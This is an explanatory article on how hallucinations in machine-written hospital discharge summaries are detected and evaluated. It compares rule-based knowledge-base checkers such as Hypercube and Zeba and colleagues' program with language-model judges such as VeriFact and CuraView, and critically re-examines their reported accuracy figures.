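When the labels contain errors, even a perfect detector gets an imperfect score. For example, if a text has 1,000 statements, 50 of which are real hallucinations, and the final labels catch 45 of those but wrongly mark 19 of the 950 correct statements, the labels are 97.6% accurate. A detector that flagged exactly the 50 real hallucinations would match 45 of the 64 statements labelled as hallucinations, so its measured recall would be 70%. Its measured precision would be 90%, because five of its correct flags would count as false alarms.

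This bias makes the detector's score too low when its errors are unrelated to the annotators' errors. If the detector tends to make the same mistakes as the annotators, its score can be too high. For example, a system that retrieves only a few passages from a long record may overlook the same contradicting sentence as a hurried clinician, and their agreement then counts as a success. Such shared mistakes are more likely in studies that show annotators a model's suggestions.

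Noisy labels also complicate comparisons between machines and people. For sentences, the VeriFact system reached 92.7% agreement with the clinicians' final labels, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 84.7%. For atomic claims, the two figures were 88.8% and 88.5%. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact, their system, exceeds the average clinician, but they compare its 92.7% for sentences with the clinicians' 88.5% for claims.

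Even the matched figures favour VeriFact, because it was compared with a majority verdict while each clinician was compared with one other clinician, and either clinician's error could cause a disagreement. If clinicians' errors were independent, 88.5% agreement between two of them would mean that each was right about 94% of the time, and 84.7% would mean about 92%. By that estimate, VeriFact was worse than a typical clinician on claims and about equal on sentences. If clinicians shared errors, their true accuracy would be lower, so these figures don't prove that either the clinicians or VeriFact did better.

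A fairer baseline compares each clinician with the majority of the others. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026), seven physicians judged whether key facts appeared in machine-written discharge summaries. On one system's summaries, each physician's κ against the majority of the other six averaged 0.67, while a panel of language models scored 0.81 against the majority of all seven. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.01 in the physicians' favour to 0.29 in the panel's. The paper claims only that the panel is not meaningfully worse than one physician, allowing a margin of 0.10. On a second system's summaries, the panel led by 0.02, but the interval extended to 0.11 in the physicians' favour, slightly past that margin.

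To show that a system is better than clinicians, researchers would need to have experts re-examine the statements on which the system and the clinicians' labels differ, without telling them which verdict came from the system. Otherwise, the score counts an error against the system whenever the system is right and most of the clinicians are wrong.

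## How do knowledge bases and symbolic reasoning flag fabricated content?

A knowledge-base detector turns the patient's record and the machine-written summary into two lists of coded facts, then compares the lists using fixed rules. If the record lists lisinopril at 5 mg and the summary lists it at 50 mg, a rule flags the dose. Computer scientists call this symbolic reasoning because the program works on explicit symbols such as codes, numbers and dates. The rules are fairly simple, and most of the difficulty is in first extracting the facts from free text.

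### From sentences to coded facts

The program described in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) splits each document into sentences. A named-entity recognizer, software that finds particular kinds of terms, then marks the diagnoses, procedures, medications and laboratory tests.

Next, the program maps each term to a code in a standard vocabulary, so that different names for the same thing match. SNOMED CT covers findings, procedures, body structures and more, RxNorm covers drugs on the US market, and LOINC covers laboratory tests. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the US National Library of Medicine maintains, links these and many other vocabularies, so a program can treat "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as one concept. RxNorm also records that Lasix is a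 brand of furosemide, a drug that makes the body shed fluid.

A code by itself isn't yet a fact. Zeba and colleagues write each fact as

*p* = (*e*, *a*, *v*, *t*),

where *e* is the entity (metoprolol), *a* the attribute (dosage), *v* the value (50 mg daily) and *t* the time (on discharge). The program finds the attribute from phrases such as "started on" or "diagnosed with", takes the value from nearby words and places the time on a timeline for that patient. A sentence that contains several such facts becomes several atomic claims.

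Negation needs separate treatment because clinical notes often list symptoms and conditions the patient doesn't have. A program that only looked up terms would find "chest pain" in "denies chest pain" and wrongly record it as a symptom. The usual method is to search for cues such as "no", "denies", "without" and "ruled out". These cues can also mislead, since "no change in pneumonia" describes a patient who has pneumonia.

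Hegselmann and colleagues tried to detect hallucinations in their annotated summaries using only the medical terms extracted by MedCAT, a concept-recognition tool. On a scale from 0 to 100, the F1 score was 10.2 for the doctor-written summaries and 5.8 for the machine-written ones. These low scores are not surprising, because an invented "mild" or a wrong dose adds no new medical term to the text. GPT-4 did clearly better, although it also missed many errors.

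### Merging the record

A fact that usually appears once in a summary may appear dozens of times in a hospital record, in different words and with different values. *ACR* (Thai, Ardulov and colleagues, 2024) is a study, mostly by Mendel staff, of searching records for patients who meet given criteria. Its patients had an average of 81 documents each. Before a detector can compare a summary with such a record, it has to merge the entries into events with properties, such as one course of furosemide with a start date, a dose and a later change of dose.

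According to Thai and colleagues, Mendel's Hypercube processes reports one at a time, converting each into coded facts and checking them against what it has already assembled about the patient. If a new fact agrees with an old one, Hypercube combines the two and assigns them higher confidence. If facts conflict, it keeps the most plausible one. Every fact retains a link to its source text.

The paper illustrates a conflict with three reports about one woman. An oncologist writes that breast cancer has spread to an ovary, a surgeon describes removing her ovaries and uterus, and a gynecologist describes a current pregnancy. She cannot be pregnant after that operation, so the program has to date the pregnancy before the operation or reject one of the reports. If it makes the wrong choice, the detector will flag a correct summary and may fail to flag a false one.

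Repeated entries can also mislead, because clinicians copy old passages into new notes and five matching entries may come from a single observation. If every copy raises the program's confidence, a copied mistake could outweigh one later correction. Hypercube is closed-source, so outsiders cannot check how it handles this.

### Comparing by rules

The detector extracts facts from the summary in the same way. Zeba and colleagues' program then pairs each claim in the summary with the most similar claim in the record and runs a series of checks. The examples below are theirs.

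| Check | What it flags | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | One text asserts what the other denies | The summary has no antibiotics prescribed, the record has three days of intravenous antibiotics |
| Numerical | A value or unit differs | Creatinine is 1.2 mg/dL in the summary and 2.1 in the record |
| Temporal | The order or duration of events differs | Fever resolves before discharge in the summary but persists until discharge in the record |
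| Mutual exclusivity | Two states cannot hold at the same time | The patient is intubated and breathing room air unaided |
| Implication | A fact appears without its expected consequence | The summary mentions pneumonia but no antibiotics |
| Presence | An important fact in the record is missing from the summary | The summary leaves out antibiotic treatment |

The last two checks look for omissions, which most detectors ignore, and they need more medical judgment than the others. A good summary leaves out most of the record, so someone has to decide which facts are important enough for the presence check. The implication rules can be wrong for some patients. For example, a rule that pneumonia implies antibiotics fails for viral pneumonia, which doesn't need them. Another rule in the paper assumes that mechanical ventilation means intubation, but doctors can also ventilate a patient through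 a mask.

Claims with no counterpart in the record are harder to judge. A diagnosis may be unmatched because it was invented, or because the software failed to extract a real one. Zeba and colleagues mark a claim "not supported" unless the program can both match and validate it. This catches inventions but also turns many extraction failures into false alarms. *CuraView* (2026), which describes a system for checking discharge summaries, defines its target as statements that contradict the patient's record. Read literally, this definition avoids some of those false alarms but leaves out invented symptoms that the record never mentions.

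### A worked example

In this invented case, a woman with heart failure spends five days in hospital. Her record includes these entries, in which "SOBOE" means shortness of breath on exertion.

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 3 March | Home meds: Lasix 40 mg daily. SOBOE x2 wks. |
| 4 March | Potassium 3.1 mmol/L |
| 6 March | Lasix increased to 80 mg daily |
| 8 March | Discharge medications: furosemide 80 mg daily, lisinopril 5 mg daily |

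A language model writes: "She had been short of breath on exertion for two weeks and had hypokalemia. She went home on furosemide 80 mg daily and lisinopril 50 mg daily." Hypokalemia is low blood potassium.

The detector first maps Lasix and furosemide to the same drug, then merges its three entries into one course of treatment, at 40 mg until 6 March and 80 mg afterwards. The comparison gives four verdicts.

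| Claim in the summary | What the detector finds in the record | Verdict | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furosemide 80 mg daily at discharge | The same drug and dose on 8 March | Supported | Yes |
| Lisinopril 50 mg daily at discharge | Lisinopril 5 mg daily | Flagged, wrong value | Yes |
| Short of breath on exertion for two weeks | Nothing, because "SOBOE" is not in its vocabulary | Flagged, no match | No |
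| Hypokalemia | A potassium result, but no such diagnosis | Flagged, no match | No |

Without the dates, the detector might get the first verdict wrong by comparing the discharge dose with the 40 mg she took at home and flagging a correct statement.

The third verdict is a false alarm caused by a missing synonym, and adding the abbreviation to the vocabulary would fix it. The fourth is a false alarm caused by a legitimate inference. A potassium level of 3.1 is below the usual lower limit of about 3.5, so any doctor would call it hypokalemia, but the detector needs a rule connecting the number to the diagnosis. Clinicians make so many inferences of this kind that nobody could write rules for all of them.

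The detector could also miss a false explanation. Suppose the summary added that doctors doubled her furosemide because her potassium was 3.1. That reason makes no sense, since furosemide lowers potassium. But the record contains both the higher dose and the potassium result, so each fact would pass. The four-part format cannot express "because", so a detector that relies on it cannot check whether one fact explains another.

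### The Mendel and Amherst study

*Faithfulness Hallucination Detection in Healthcare AI*, a study by Mendel and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, was one of the first to test this kind of detector on machine-written medical summaries. A workshop at the KDD data-mining conference accepted it in August 2024. GPT-4o and Llama-3 each summarized the same 50 notes from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified hospital records, and clinicians annotated the resulting 100 summaries by hand.

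Sun and colleagues describe three main categories of error. Medical event inconsistencies are errors in the content of the record, and the team divided them into patient information, patient history, symptoms and diagnoses or surgical procedures, medicine-related instructions, and follow-up. Chronological inconsistencies are errors in the timeline. Incorrect reasoning is a faulty explanation or conclusion attached to correct information.

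Two sets of counts are in circulation.

| | GPT-4o, smaller count | GPT-4o, larger count | Llama-3, smaller count | Llama-3, larger count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical event inconsistency | 21 | 327 | 19 | 271 |
| Incorrect reasoning | 44 | 114 | 26 | 53 |
| Chronological inconsistency | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The smaller numbers, from Mendel's press release, are very probably counts of affected summaries, because Clinical Trials Arena describes the 21 and the 19 that way. The larger numbers, from MedCity News, are counts of individual errors.

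The first row still looks odd, because 327 errors in 21 summaries would be about 16 per summary. The 21 are probably only the summaries with incorrect statements, while the 327 errors also include over-general statements, which the team found in all 50 of GPT-4o's summaries. TechTarget prints 18 instead of 19 for Llama-3, presumably by mistake.

The incorrect reasoning errors in the table are the most worrying for a rule-based detector because, as with the furosemide example, comparing one fact at a time is a poor way to find them. GPT-4o often made what the team called "bold, two-step reasoning statements", and 44 of its 50 summaries contained at least one faulty inference. Llama-3 tended to repeat details as they stood, and 26 of its summaries contained one.

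The team tried two automatic detectors, Hypercube and a system based on GPT-4o. According to Sun and colleagues, both showed promise but had limitations such as overestimation or false positives. Clinical Trials Arena reports that Hypercube tended to overestimate the number of hallucinations but also found some that the experts had missed. Neither source gives recall, precision or false-alarm rates, so we can't tell which detector was better or how much clinician time either would save.

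Hypercube may have found errors that the experts missed, since each of the two annotators in the study by Hegselmann and colleagues overlooked hallucinations that the other caught. Part of Hypercube's apparent overestimation may therefore come from gaps in the experts' labels.

The team proposed Hypercube as a first step before expert review. Over-flagging is tolerable in that role because a clinician can dismiss a false alarm. Low recall would be a bigger problem, since a clinician who reads only the flagged passages will not see the errors Hypercube missed.

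Mendel has a commercial interest in the result. PharmaVoice reports that it sells Hypercube, including through Google Cloud's marketplace. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4o and Llama-3, so the error counts don't show how often current models hallucinate. But turning a hospital record into coded facts is still difficult, because the difficulty depends mainly on the record.

### Sound rules, faulty facts

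Thai and colleagues' study of patient searches suggests that Hypercube's reasoning engine is not the source of its mistakes. The study used 113 queries about cancer patients, such as "patients with advanced NSCLC" (a type of lung cancer), and the records of 1,436 patients. To produce the correct answers, clinical experts read every record and entered the relevant facts by hand, and the engine then ran the queries on those facts. When medical experts separately judged a random sample of 1,000 query-patient pairs, they agreed with the engine every time.

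The researchers then had Hypercube itself extract the facts from the original text. Its results were much worse, especially for queries that few patients matched.

| Patients who truly match the query | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 76% | 87% |
| 10 to 49 | 56% | 55% |
| 1 to 9 | 33% | 41% |

The same engine answered perfectly when it used facts that people had entered but was often wrong when it used facts that software had extracted, so most of the errors probably arose during extraction and merging. The perfect agreement is a little less impressive than it sounds, because 82 of the 113 queries matched fewer than ten patients, and so the right answer was nearly always "no" in a random sample of pairs.

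Hypercube still did better than GPT-4 did when it read passages retrieved by a search tool. Hypercube's F1 scores for the three groups of queries were 79, 52 and 36, compared with 53, 41 and 26 for GPT-4. Both systems did worse on patients with more documents, though Hypercube's scores fell less.

These figures are for patient search, so they don't apply directly to hallucination detection. But a hallucination detector depends on the same kind of extraction and probably needs more of it, because it has to find the matching fact for every claim in a summary, while a patient query may depend on only two or three facts.

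The results are also hard to reconcile with Mendel's press release two months later, which promised "scalable clinical reasoning without hallucinations". Thai and colleagues extend the term "hallucination" to searches that return patients who don't fit the query. By that definition, two-thirds of the patients that Hypercube returned for the rarest queries were hallucinations.

### A fact-checker with published figures

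Zeba and colleagues do publish detailed results for their program. They call it "LLM-free", meaning that no large language model takes part in the checking. It isn't purely rule-based, though. To pair claims, it uses BioClinicalBERT and Sentence-BERT, neural networks that turn a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For a summary claim **s** and a record claim **r** in this form, the program calculates

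similarity = (**s** · **r**) / (‖**s**‖ ‖**r**‖).

This score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors, and a value near 1 means the sentences have similar meanings. The program picks the record claim with the highest score before applying the rules.

The whole process is repeatable because the networks give the same numbers for the same sentence every time. But the networks also determine which facts the rules compare, and they give almost identical numbers to sentences about a patient's potassium on admission and at discharge. If a network pairs a discharge result with the admission result, the numerical check will flag a correct value.

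The researchers tested the program on 3,786 claims from 104 summaries of records in MIMIC-III, an older collection of de-identified intensive care records. They report 89% precision and 82% recall for recognizing *supported* claims, but a hospital looking for hallucinations needs the figures for unsupported ones. The paper gives two of the four counts below, and the other two can be calculated from the reported recall and the total number of claims.

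| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 656 | 288 | 944 |
| Supported | 502 | 2,340 | 2,842 |
| Total | 1,158 | 2,628 | 3,786 |

Scored as a hallucination detector, the program has a recall of 69%, a precision of 57% and a false-alarm rate of 18%. In an average summary, it flags 11 claims, about five of them wrongly, and misses nearly three unsupported ones. Its accuracy is 79%, but a program that never flagged anything would have scored 75%.

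One in four of these claims was unsupported. If only 5% had been, and the program had otherwise performed the same, just 17% of the claims it flagged would have been real errors.

Even these figures may overstate the program's accuracy, because a clinician checked its verdicts after seeing them, and people who see a machine's answer first tend to agree with it. Two clinicians also judged about 85% of a random subset of summaries clinically acceptable, yet by the paper's counts the average summary contained nine unsupported claims. Perhaps most of those claims were trivial, or the labels were stricter than the clinicians' own standard.

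Zeba and colleagues compare their program with *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system that uses a language model differently. The model never receives the patient's record. Software first picks out the medical concepts in a claim. The model receives these concepts and a description of how the hospital's database is organized, then writes a query to test the claim. The query runs on the record, and a doctor who can't read the query can still look at the rows it returns. DOSSIER also uses a store of general medical facts.

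Zeba and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 2 judged 70.7% of claims correctly by itself and 78.6% with DOSSIER. The gain was smaller with weaker models, at about four percentage points for Claude 1 and less than two for Code Llama, perhaps because weaker models write worse queries. All three models are now very old, and a current one would presumably write better queries.

Zeba and colleagues describe their 79.1% as a new best result. It beats DOSSIER by half a percentage point, less than the sampling error of about 1.3 points for a test of this size. They also do not describe running the other systems on the same 3,786 claims. The comparison is therefore no evidence that their program is better, though it suggests that a checker without a large language model could match one built on a 2023 model.

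### Traceability, gaps and upkeep

Rule-based checking is attractive mainly because a clinician can see why the detector flagged something. A flag for the lisinopril error can show the two doses side by side with a link to the discharge medication list, so the reader can check it in seconds. Wael Salloum, Mendel's co-founder, told PharmaVoice that many doctors say they spend longer verifying a summary against the original record than they would reading the record itself. Salloum has a commercial interest, but the complaint is consistent with the annotation studies, in which searching the record seems to take much of the time.

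Traceability helps most when a summary contradicts the record and least when it invents something. If a summary contains a made-up diagnosis, the detector can show only that it found no match, so the clinician has to search the record to confirm that the diagnosis isn't there. The clinician has to do the same search each time a missing synonym causes a false alarm.

Repeatability lets staff test a changed rule or an added term by running the new version on old notes and seeing exactly which verdicts change. Mistakes repeat too, so a detector whose vocabulary lacks "SOBOE" will raise the same false alarm whenever a doctor uses it. These alarms annoy readers, but a single correction removes them all. Systems that use a language model for extraction, as Hypercube does, may not be fully repeatable, because only the reasoning after extraction follows fixed rules.

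Zeba and colleagues report that their program is less reliable for rare cancers, childhood metabolic disorders and complex transplant cases. General vocabularies include only some of the terms used in these specialties, and the program may lack information about which treatments a diagnosis implies. These patients also tend to have complicated records, in which a clinician is more likely to overlook an error.

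Someone also has to keep the system up to date. The National Library of Medicine updates UMLS every quarter, but it cannot supply each hospital's private abbreviations or decide which facts a summary must include. Clinicians have to write and check those rules, so the method still takes expert time. That time grows mainly with the number of terms and rules, whereas annotation time grows with every extra note. A hospital that produces a thousand notes a day can use the same vocabulary as one that produces a hundred.

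The method is most promising for facts that hospitals already store as structured data, such as prescriptions, allergies and laboratory results. The detector then extracts facts only from the summary, so it is much less likely to misread the record. Zeba and colleagues suggest using their program to compare the drugs and doses in a text with the patient's medication list and allergy record. This check would have caught the tenfold lisinopril error, and probably the amoxicillin prescribed despite a penicillin allergy. It would not have caught a wrong account of why a doctor changed a dose.

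## How do language models check a summary against the patient's record?

A language model can check a summary by reading the relevant parts of the patient's record and judging whether they support each claim, without medical codes or hand-written rules. A capable model can connect "SOBOE" with shortness of breath on exertion, or a potassium of 3.1 with hypokalemia, both of which caused false alarms in the knowledge-base example. It is harder to find the right passages in a long record and to know how far to trust the model's judgment.

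VeriFact, from Stanford, is the best-documented system of this kind. It splits the summary and the record into short statements, searches the record for facts relevant to each statement in the summary, and passes both to a language-model judge, a model prompted to assess another model's output.

### Splitting the text

VeriFact first cuts the summary into passages of up to about 100 words, breaking where the topic seems to change. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters then lists the atomic claims in each passage. The model is prompted to make each claim clear when read alone, so it has to replace pronouns with names or nouns.

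The summary of the man with the infected bile duct includes the sentence "Due to worsening septic shock, the patient required vasopressors and was intubated." Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure. The model splits the sentence into two claims, that he required vasopressors due to worsening septic shock and that he was intubated due to worsening septic shock. Both claims keep the reason, so VeriFact can check the reason as well as the event. Zeba and colleagues' four-part facts had no place for a reason.

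VeriFact splits every note in the patient's record in the same way and stores the resulting statements in a database. It calls them facts because it assumes that the record is true.

If the model omits a claim when splitting the text, no later step will check it. Models differ widely in how well they split clinical text. In a comparison included with *FactEHR*, a dataset built from 2,168 clinical notes from three hospital systems, Google's Gemini produced highly relevant and correct facts, while Llama-3 produced fewer and less consistent ones. VeriFact uses a later Llama model to split text.

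### Finding the relevant facts

For each claim, VeriFact retrieves between 5 and 50 facts from the database. Chung and colleagues compared three ways of searching. Dense search picks the facts closest in meaning to the claim, using lists of numbers like those in Zeba and colleagues' program. Hybrid search also looks for shared words, which helps with drug names and abbreviations. The third method runs a hybrid search, and then a separate model, the reranker, processes the claim together with each candidate fact and scores the fact's relevance. Reranking is slower but better at distinguishing relevant facts from irrelevant ones, because the first two methods encode the claim and the fact separately.

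VeriFact removes exact duplicates but not near-duplicates. In the intubation example, the facts "intubated for the procedure" and "intubated for the procedures" each take up a place in the list.

### The judge's verdict

The judge receives the claim, the retrieved facts, and the type of note each fact came from. For the claim about septic shock, the facts retrieved from the nursing notes showed that staff had intubated the man for the procedure, that he returned to intensive care intubated, and that staff removed the tube shortly afterwards. The judge marked this claim "not supported", explaining that he was intubated for procedures, and marked the claim about vasopressors as supported. VeriFact then adds up the verdicts in a score sheet for the whole summary.

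A clinician can compare the reason with the retrieved facts, but a sensible-looking reason can still be wrong. For example, the judge's own prompt instructs the model to reject the claim that a patient's diabetes is poorly controlled, on the grounds that her hemoglobin A1c (a measure of average blood sugar) is 6.8% and "within normal range". The verdict is reasonable, but 6.8% is in the diabetic range, which starts at 6.5%.

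The order of the facts can also change the judge's verdict. In another of Chung and colleagues' examples, VeriFact checked the claim that a patient's mental state was altered because he took Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. Its search returned seven facts, including a nurse's record that he took Ambien instead of methadone and two facts from doctors' notes that attributed his mental state to infection. The judge labeled the claim "not supported" and cited the infection when the facts were listed by relevance, but labeled it "supported" when the same facts were listed by date. For the second verdict it cited the nurse's note, which did not link the Ambien to his mental state.

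The order made little difference to agreement with clinicians across the whole dataset, but that average is less reassuring for a doctor who has to act on one verdict.

### Atomic claims or sentences?

Chung and colleagues ran the same process with sentences instead of atomic claims. Of the sentences from doctor-written accounts, 19.8% were invalid, compared with 0.4% of the atomic claims. Doctors often write in lists and fragments, and a sentence splitter leaves these as they are. A fragment such as "Found to be supratherapeutic" does not identify the drug whose level was too high. A language model that rewrites the whole passage can often fill in the missing subject from the surrounding text.

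Checking each atomic claim separately also shows which parts of a sentence are wrong. The sentence about septic shock is right about the vasopressors but wrong about the intubation, so a clinician given one verdict for the whole sentence would still have to find the error.

Surprisingly, VeriFact agreed with clinicians more often on sentences (92.7%) than on atomic claims (88.8%) in machine-written summaries. One likely reason is that the sentence version also stored the patient's record as sentences. Sentences contain about 2.2 times as much information as atomic claims, so a judge given 50 sentences had far more evidence than one given 50 claims. A fairer test would give both versions the same amount of text.

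### Agreement by author

The test used VeriFact-BHC, a dataset of 13,290 statements from accounts of 100 MIMIC-III hospital stays written by doctors and by Llama. The table shows the best agreement the January 2025 preprint reports between VeriFact and the clinicians' final labels. The last column combines "not supported" and "not addressed" into one negative verdict.

| Text and unit | Three verdicts | Two verdicts |
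|---|---|---|
| Machine-written, atomic claims | 88.8% | 89.3% |
| Machine-written, sentences | 92.7% | 92.8% |
| Doctor-written, atomic claims | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Doctor-written, sentences | 66.8% | 78.5% |

Each figure is the best result from 72 combinations of settings. The researchers chose the best combinations using the same data that produced the reported figures, so the figures are probably slightly too high.

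VeriFact's 92.7% result applies only to machine-written sentences. It did much worse on doctor-written text, partly because it tends to label statements "not supported" where clinicians label them "not addressed". Merging the two labels removes that confusion and raises the result by 12 to 14 percentage points. The rest of the gap is probably because doctors drew on notes and conversations that VeriFact didn't have. Llama wrote its summaries from the same notes that VeriFact searched.

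The same Llama model wrote, split and judged the machine-written summaries. If it misreads an abbreviation when writing a summary, it may well misread it again when checking the summary.

*NEJM AI* published the study online in December 2025. Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text* gives the published version's best agreement as 93.2%. According to Chung and colleagues' documentation for the final dataset, the published study tested nine judge models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The gain of half a percentage point over the preprint's best result is too small to count as a real improvement, since the 95% confidence interval for that earlier result ran from 91.0% to 94.2%.

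### Detection of unsupported claims

When most claims are correct, agreement can be high even if a system misses many of the errors. The preprint's agreement tables allow a rough estimate of how well VeriFact finds unsupported claims.

For the merged negative verdict, Chung and colleagues report both percent agreement and Gwet's AC1. With two labels, AC1 takes chance agreement to be

chance = 2π(1 − π),

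where π is the average of two shares: the share of claims that VeriFact marked as unsupported and the share that the clinicians did. For doctor-written claims, agreement of 79.2% and an AC1 of 0.61 imply that π is about 37%, so the two shares add up to 74%. VeriFact and the clinicians disagreed on 21% of claims. The claims that both marked as unsupported must therefore make up (74 − 21) ÷ 2, or about 27% of the total. F1 is then 2 × 27 ÷ 74, or roughly 0.72.

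The same calculation for machine-written claims gives only upper limits, because the published AC1 is rounded to two decimals.

| Atomic claims, two verdicts | Doctor-written | Machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 79.2% | 89.3% |
| AC1 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Average share marked unsupported | about 37% | at most 8% |
| Marked unsupported by both | about 27% | at most 3% |
| F1 for unsupported claims | about 0.72 | at most 0.34 |

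VeriFact therefore agreed with clinicians more often on the text where it was worse at finding unsupported claims. If its precision and recall on machine-written claims were equal, about two-thirds or more of its flags would be wrong, and it would miss about two-thirds or more of the claims that clinicians marked unsupported. A program that marked every machine-written claim as supported would probably have agreed with the clinicians more often than VeriFact did, unless the clinicians marked about twice as many claims unsupported as VeriFact did. For machine-written sentences, rounding leaves more uncertainty, and F1 could be as high as 0.59.

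Some of this weakness may come from the labels, since even a very good checker would have struggled to match the majority verdict on claims the clinicians disagreed about. But the 92.7% is not evidence that VeriFact can catch hallucinations reliably.

### CuraView's graph of the record

CuraView, a system that researchers in South Korea and China described in May 2026, organizes the record before searching it. It uses GraphRAG, a method from Microsoft in which a language model turns documents into a network of linked items. CuraView's network connects items such as diagnoses, drugs, test results and symptoms, using link types such as "prescribed" or "contraindicated with". This is meant to bring together evidence from separate parts of the record. A plain search for a drug might find the prescription but miss the allergy that makes it dangerous.

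The graph has to be built carefully. From one patient's record, the standard GraphRAG prompt produced a graph of 240 items in seven unconnected pieces, with three separate entries for the same patient. The researchers rewrote the prompt to allow one patient per graph, merge synonyms and group individual blood measurements into standard panels, which reduced the graph to 58 connected items. According to *CuraView*, the change also raised the detection F1 from 0.553 to 0.791.

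To check a sentence, CuraView finds the 20 most relevant items, adds their immediate neighbours and passes them all to a judge. The judge explains its reasoning, names the type of any error it finds, and assigns one of four grades.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | The record explicitly supports the statement | A diagnosis matches a diagnostic code |
| E2 | The record supports it indirectly | "Has diabetes", when the patient takes metformin long-term |
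| E3 | The record has no support for it | An invented appendectomy |
| E4 | The record contradicts it | Aspirin 325 mg, when the record has 81 mg |

E4 is narrower than VeriFact's "not supported", which also includes partly supported claims. This makes E4 useful for urgent alerts, because the judge has to cite the conflicting entry and a clinician can look at it straight away. Software rejects inconsistent answers, such as a hallucination graded E1, and the judge gets up to three more attempts.

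### CuraView's scores

The researchers tested CuraView on 1,103 sentences from 50 patients in MIMIC-IV. They took doctors' accounts of hospital stays and had a language model plant seven types of error, such as a wrong dose, a wrong date or an invented event. The record of what the model changed served as the ground truth, so the test needed almost no human annotation. The automatic labels matched the researchers' manual review of a sample about 97% of the time.

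The main version uses Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model that the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) on planted errors from another 200 patients. It found 90.9% of the contradictions with 76.5% precision, and 83.5% of all errors with 81.2% precision. The table compares its F1 scores with those of other versions.

| Judge and search method | F1, contradictions | F1, all errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, graph | 0.554 | 0.777 |
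| Fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, graph | 0.831 | 0.823 |
| Qwen3-Plus, graph | 0.791 | 0.658 |
| Qwen3-Plus, plain text search | Not reported | 0.639 |

*CuraView* emphasizes that fine-tuning improved F1 for contradictions by 50%, but F1 for all errors rose only from 0.777 to 0.823. The original model apparently detected most errors already but graded many contradictions as merely unsupported, so fine-tuning mainly taught it to apply the grades correctly.

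The table also provides little evidence that the graph explains CuraView's lead over plain text search. The paper credits the graph, but it compares a fine-tuned judge that has the graph with a different, untuned judge that doesn't. When Qwen3-Plus is the judge in both cases, the graph raises F1 only from 0.639 to 0.658. A badly built graph clearly does harm, but this test doesn't show that a good one is much better than plain text search.

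Planted errors are also far more common than real ones, since the default setting rewrites 40% of sentences. If the test set had that proportion, the fine-tuned model's false-alarm rate was about 13%. In a text where 5% of sentences contain errors, only about 25% of the sentences flagged by the same model would actually contain one.

The biggest concern is invented facts, for which the fine-tuned model's F1 was 0.111, the lowest of the seven types. This may understate how well it detects them, because the scores by type probably count an error as missed if the judge flags it but assigns it the wrong type. That would explain why no type scored above 0.625 when the overall result was much higher. Even so, CuraView missed a larger share of invented facts than of contradictions, since its recall was lower for all errors than for contradictions alone.

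Most errors in real summaries may be invented facts. CuraView flagged 45 of the 154 sentences in 25 summaries by Meditron-7B, an older medical language model, and classed 38 of the 45 as invented facts. No clinician checked these flags, so Meditron may invent a great deal, or CuraView may raise many false alarms.

### Retrieval misses

If the search doesn't return the fact that supports a claim, the judge will probably flag a correct statement. This happened often when VeriFact retrieved only a few facts. When VeriFact searched the whole record, reranked the facts and put them in date order, agreement on machine-written claims rose steadily as it retrieved more facts.

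| Facts retrieved per claim | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 5 | 70.9% |
| 10 | 77.3% |
| 25 | 85.3% |
| 50 | 88.8% |

The researchers stopped at 50 facts because of their hardware, and more might have helped further. But for doctor-written sentences, agreement on two verdicts levelled off at 10 to 25 facts, then fell slightly.

An error can also go undetected when the search misses part of the record. In the invented case of the woman with heart failure, a search might return her 40 mg dose of furosemide on admission but not the later increase to 80 mg. The judge would then accept a summary that wrongly listed 40 mg as her discharge dose.

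*CuraView* reports no relationship between the length of a patient's record and detection accuracy, but its graphs are small, with about 28 items per patient on average. Twenty items and their neighbours would cover most of such a graph, so the result is little evidence of how accurate detection would be for a patient with years of notes.

Retrieval may be unnecessary for many patients. The median record in VeriFact's test had 25 notes and roughly 9,400 words, which a current language model can read at once. Giving the judge the whole record would prevent errors caused by the search missing relevant text, though the judge could still overlook something.

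### Wrong and missing entries in the record

VeriFact prompts the judge to treat the retrieved facts as correct. If a doctor corrects a misdiagnosis in a later note, the old entry stays in the database and the search can still return it. Restricting the search to the current hospital stay would remove some outdated facts, but it reduced agreement on machine-written claims from 88.8% to 83.6%. Dates help only if the judge uses them properly, as the Ambien example shows.

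The record also leaves out much of what clinicians know. Chung and colleagues point out that a doctor who edits a machine-written draft may add facts from the bedside that are in no earlier note, so they expect agreement on atomic claims to fall from 88.8% towards the 79.2% found for doctor-written text. A summary for a patient who is new to a hospital would receive many "not addressed" verdicts, even if it were accurate.

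Some treatments appear in the record only by implication. CuraView flagged a correct statement that a patient received an intravenous infusion for dehydration, because the procedure records didn't list it. It missed the planted word "severe" before "chest pain", because the record had no measurement to compare it with. "Severe" is the same kind of subtle addition as the invented "mild" pneumonia in Hegselmann and colleagues' protocol.

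### Computing cost

VeriFact ran on one machine with four graphics processors, using models that a hospital can download and run without sending records elsewhere. Chung and colleagues don't give a cost per summary, but their design allows a rough count of requests to the model. A median record of 9,400 words makes at least 94 passages, and VeriFact has two prompts for each passage, one to check whether it contains any claims and one to list them, for a total of nearly 190 requests. A median machine-written summary adds only 28 verdicts. Most of the computing therefore goes into extracting claims from the record, which the hospital has to do only once for each note.

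*CuraView* reports a cost of about $0.039 per patient when a commercial provider runs the model. At that price, checking 1,000 summaries a day would cost $39 a day, compared with $20,000 for the fastest human annotation in the earlier example. At $100 an hour, $39 buys about 23 minutes of a clinician's time, so the running cost of such a checker would depend almost entirely on how many flags clinicians have to review and how long each review takes.

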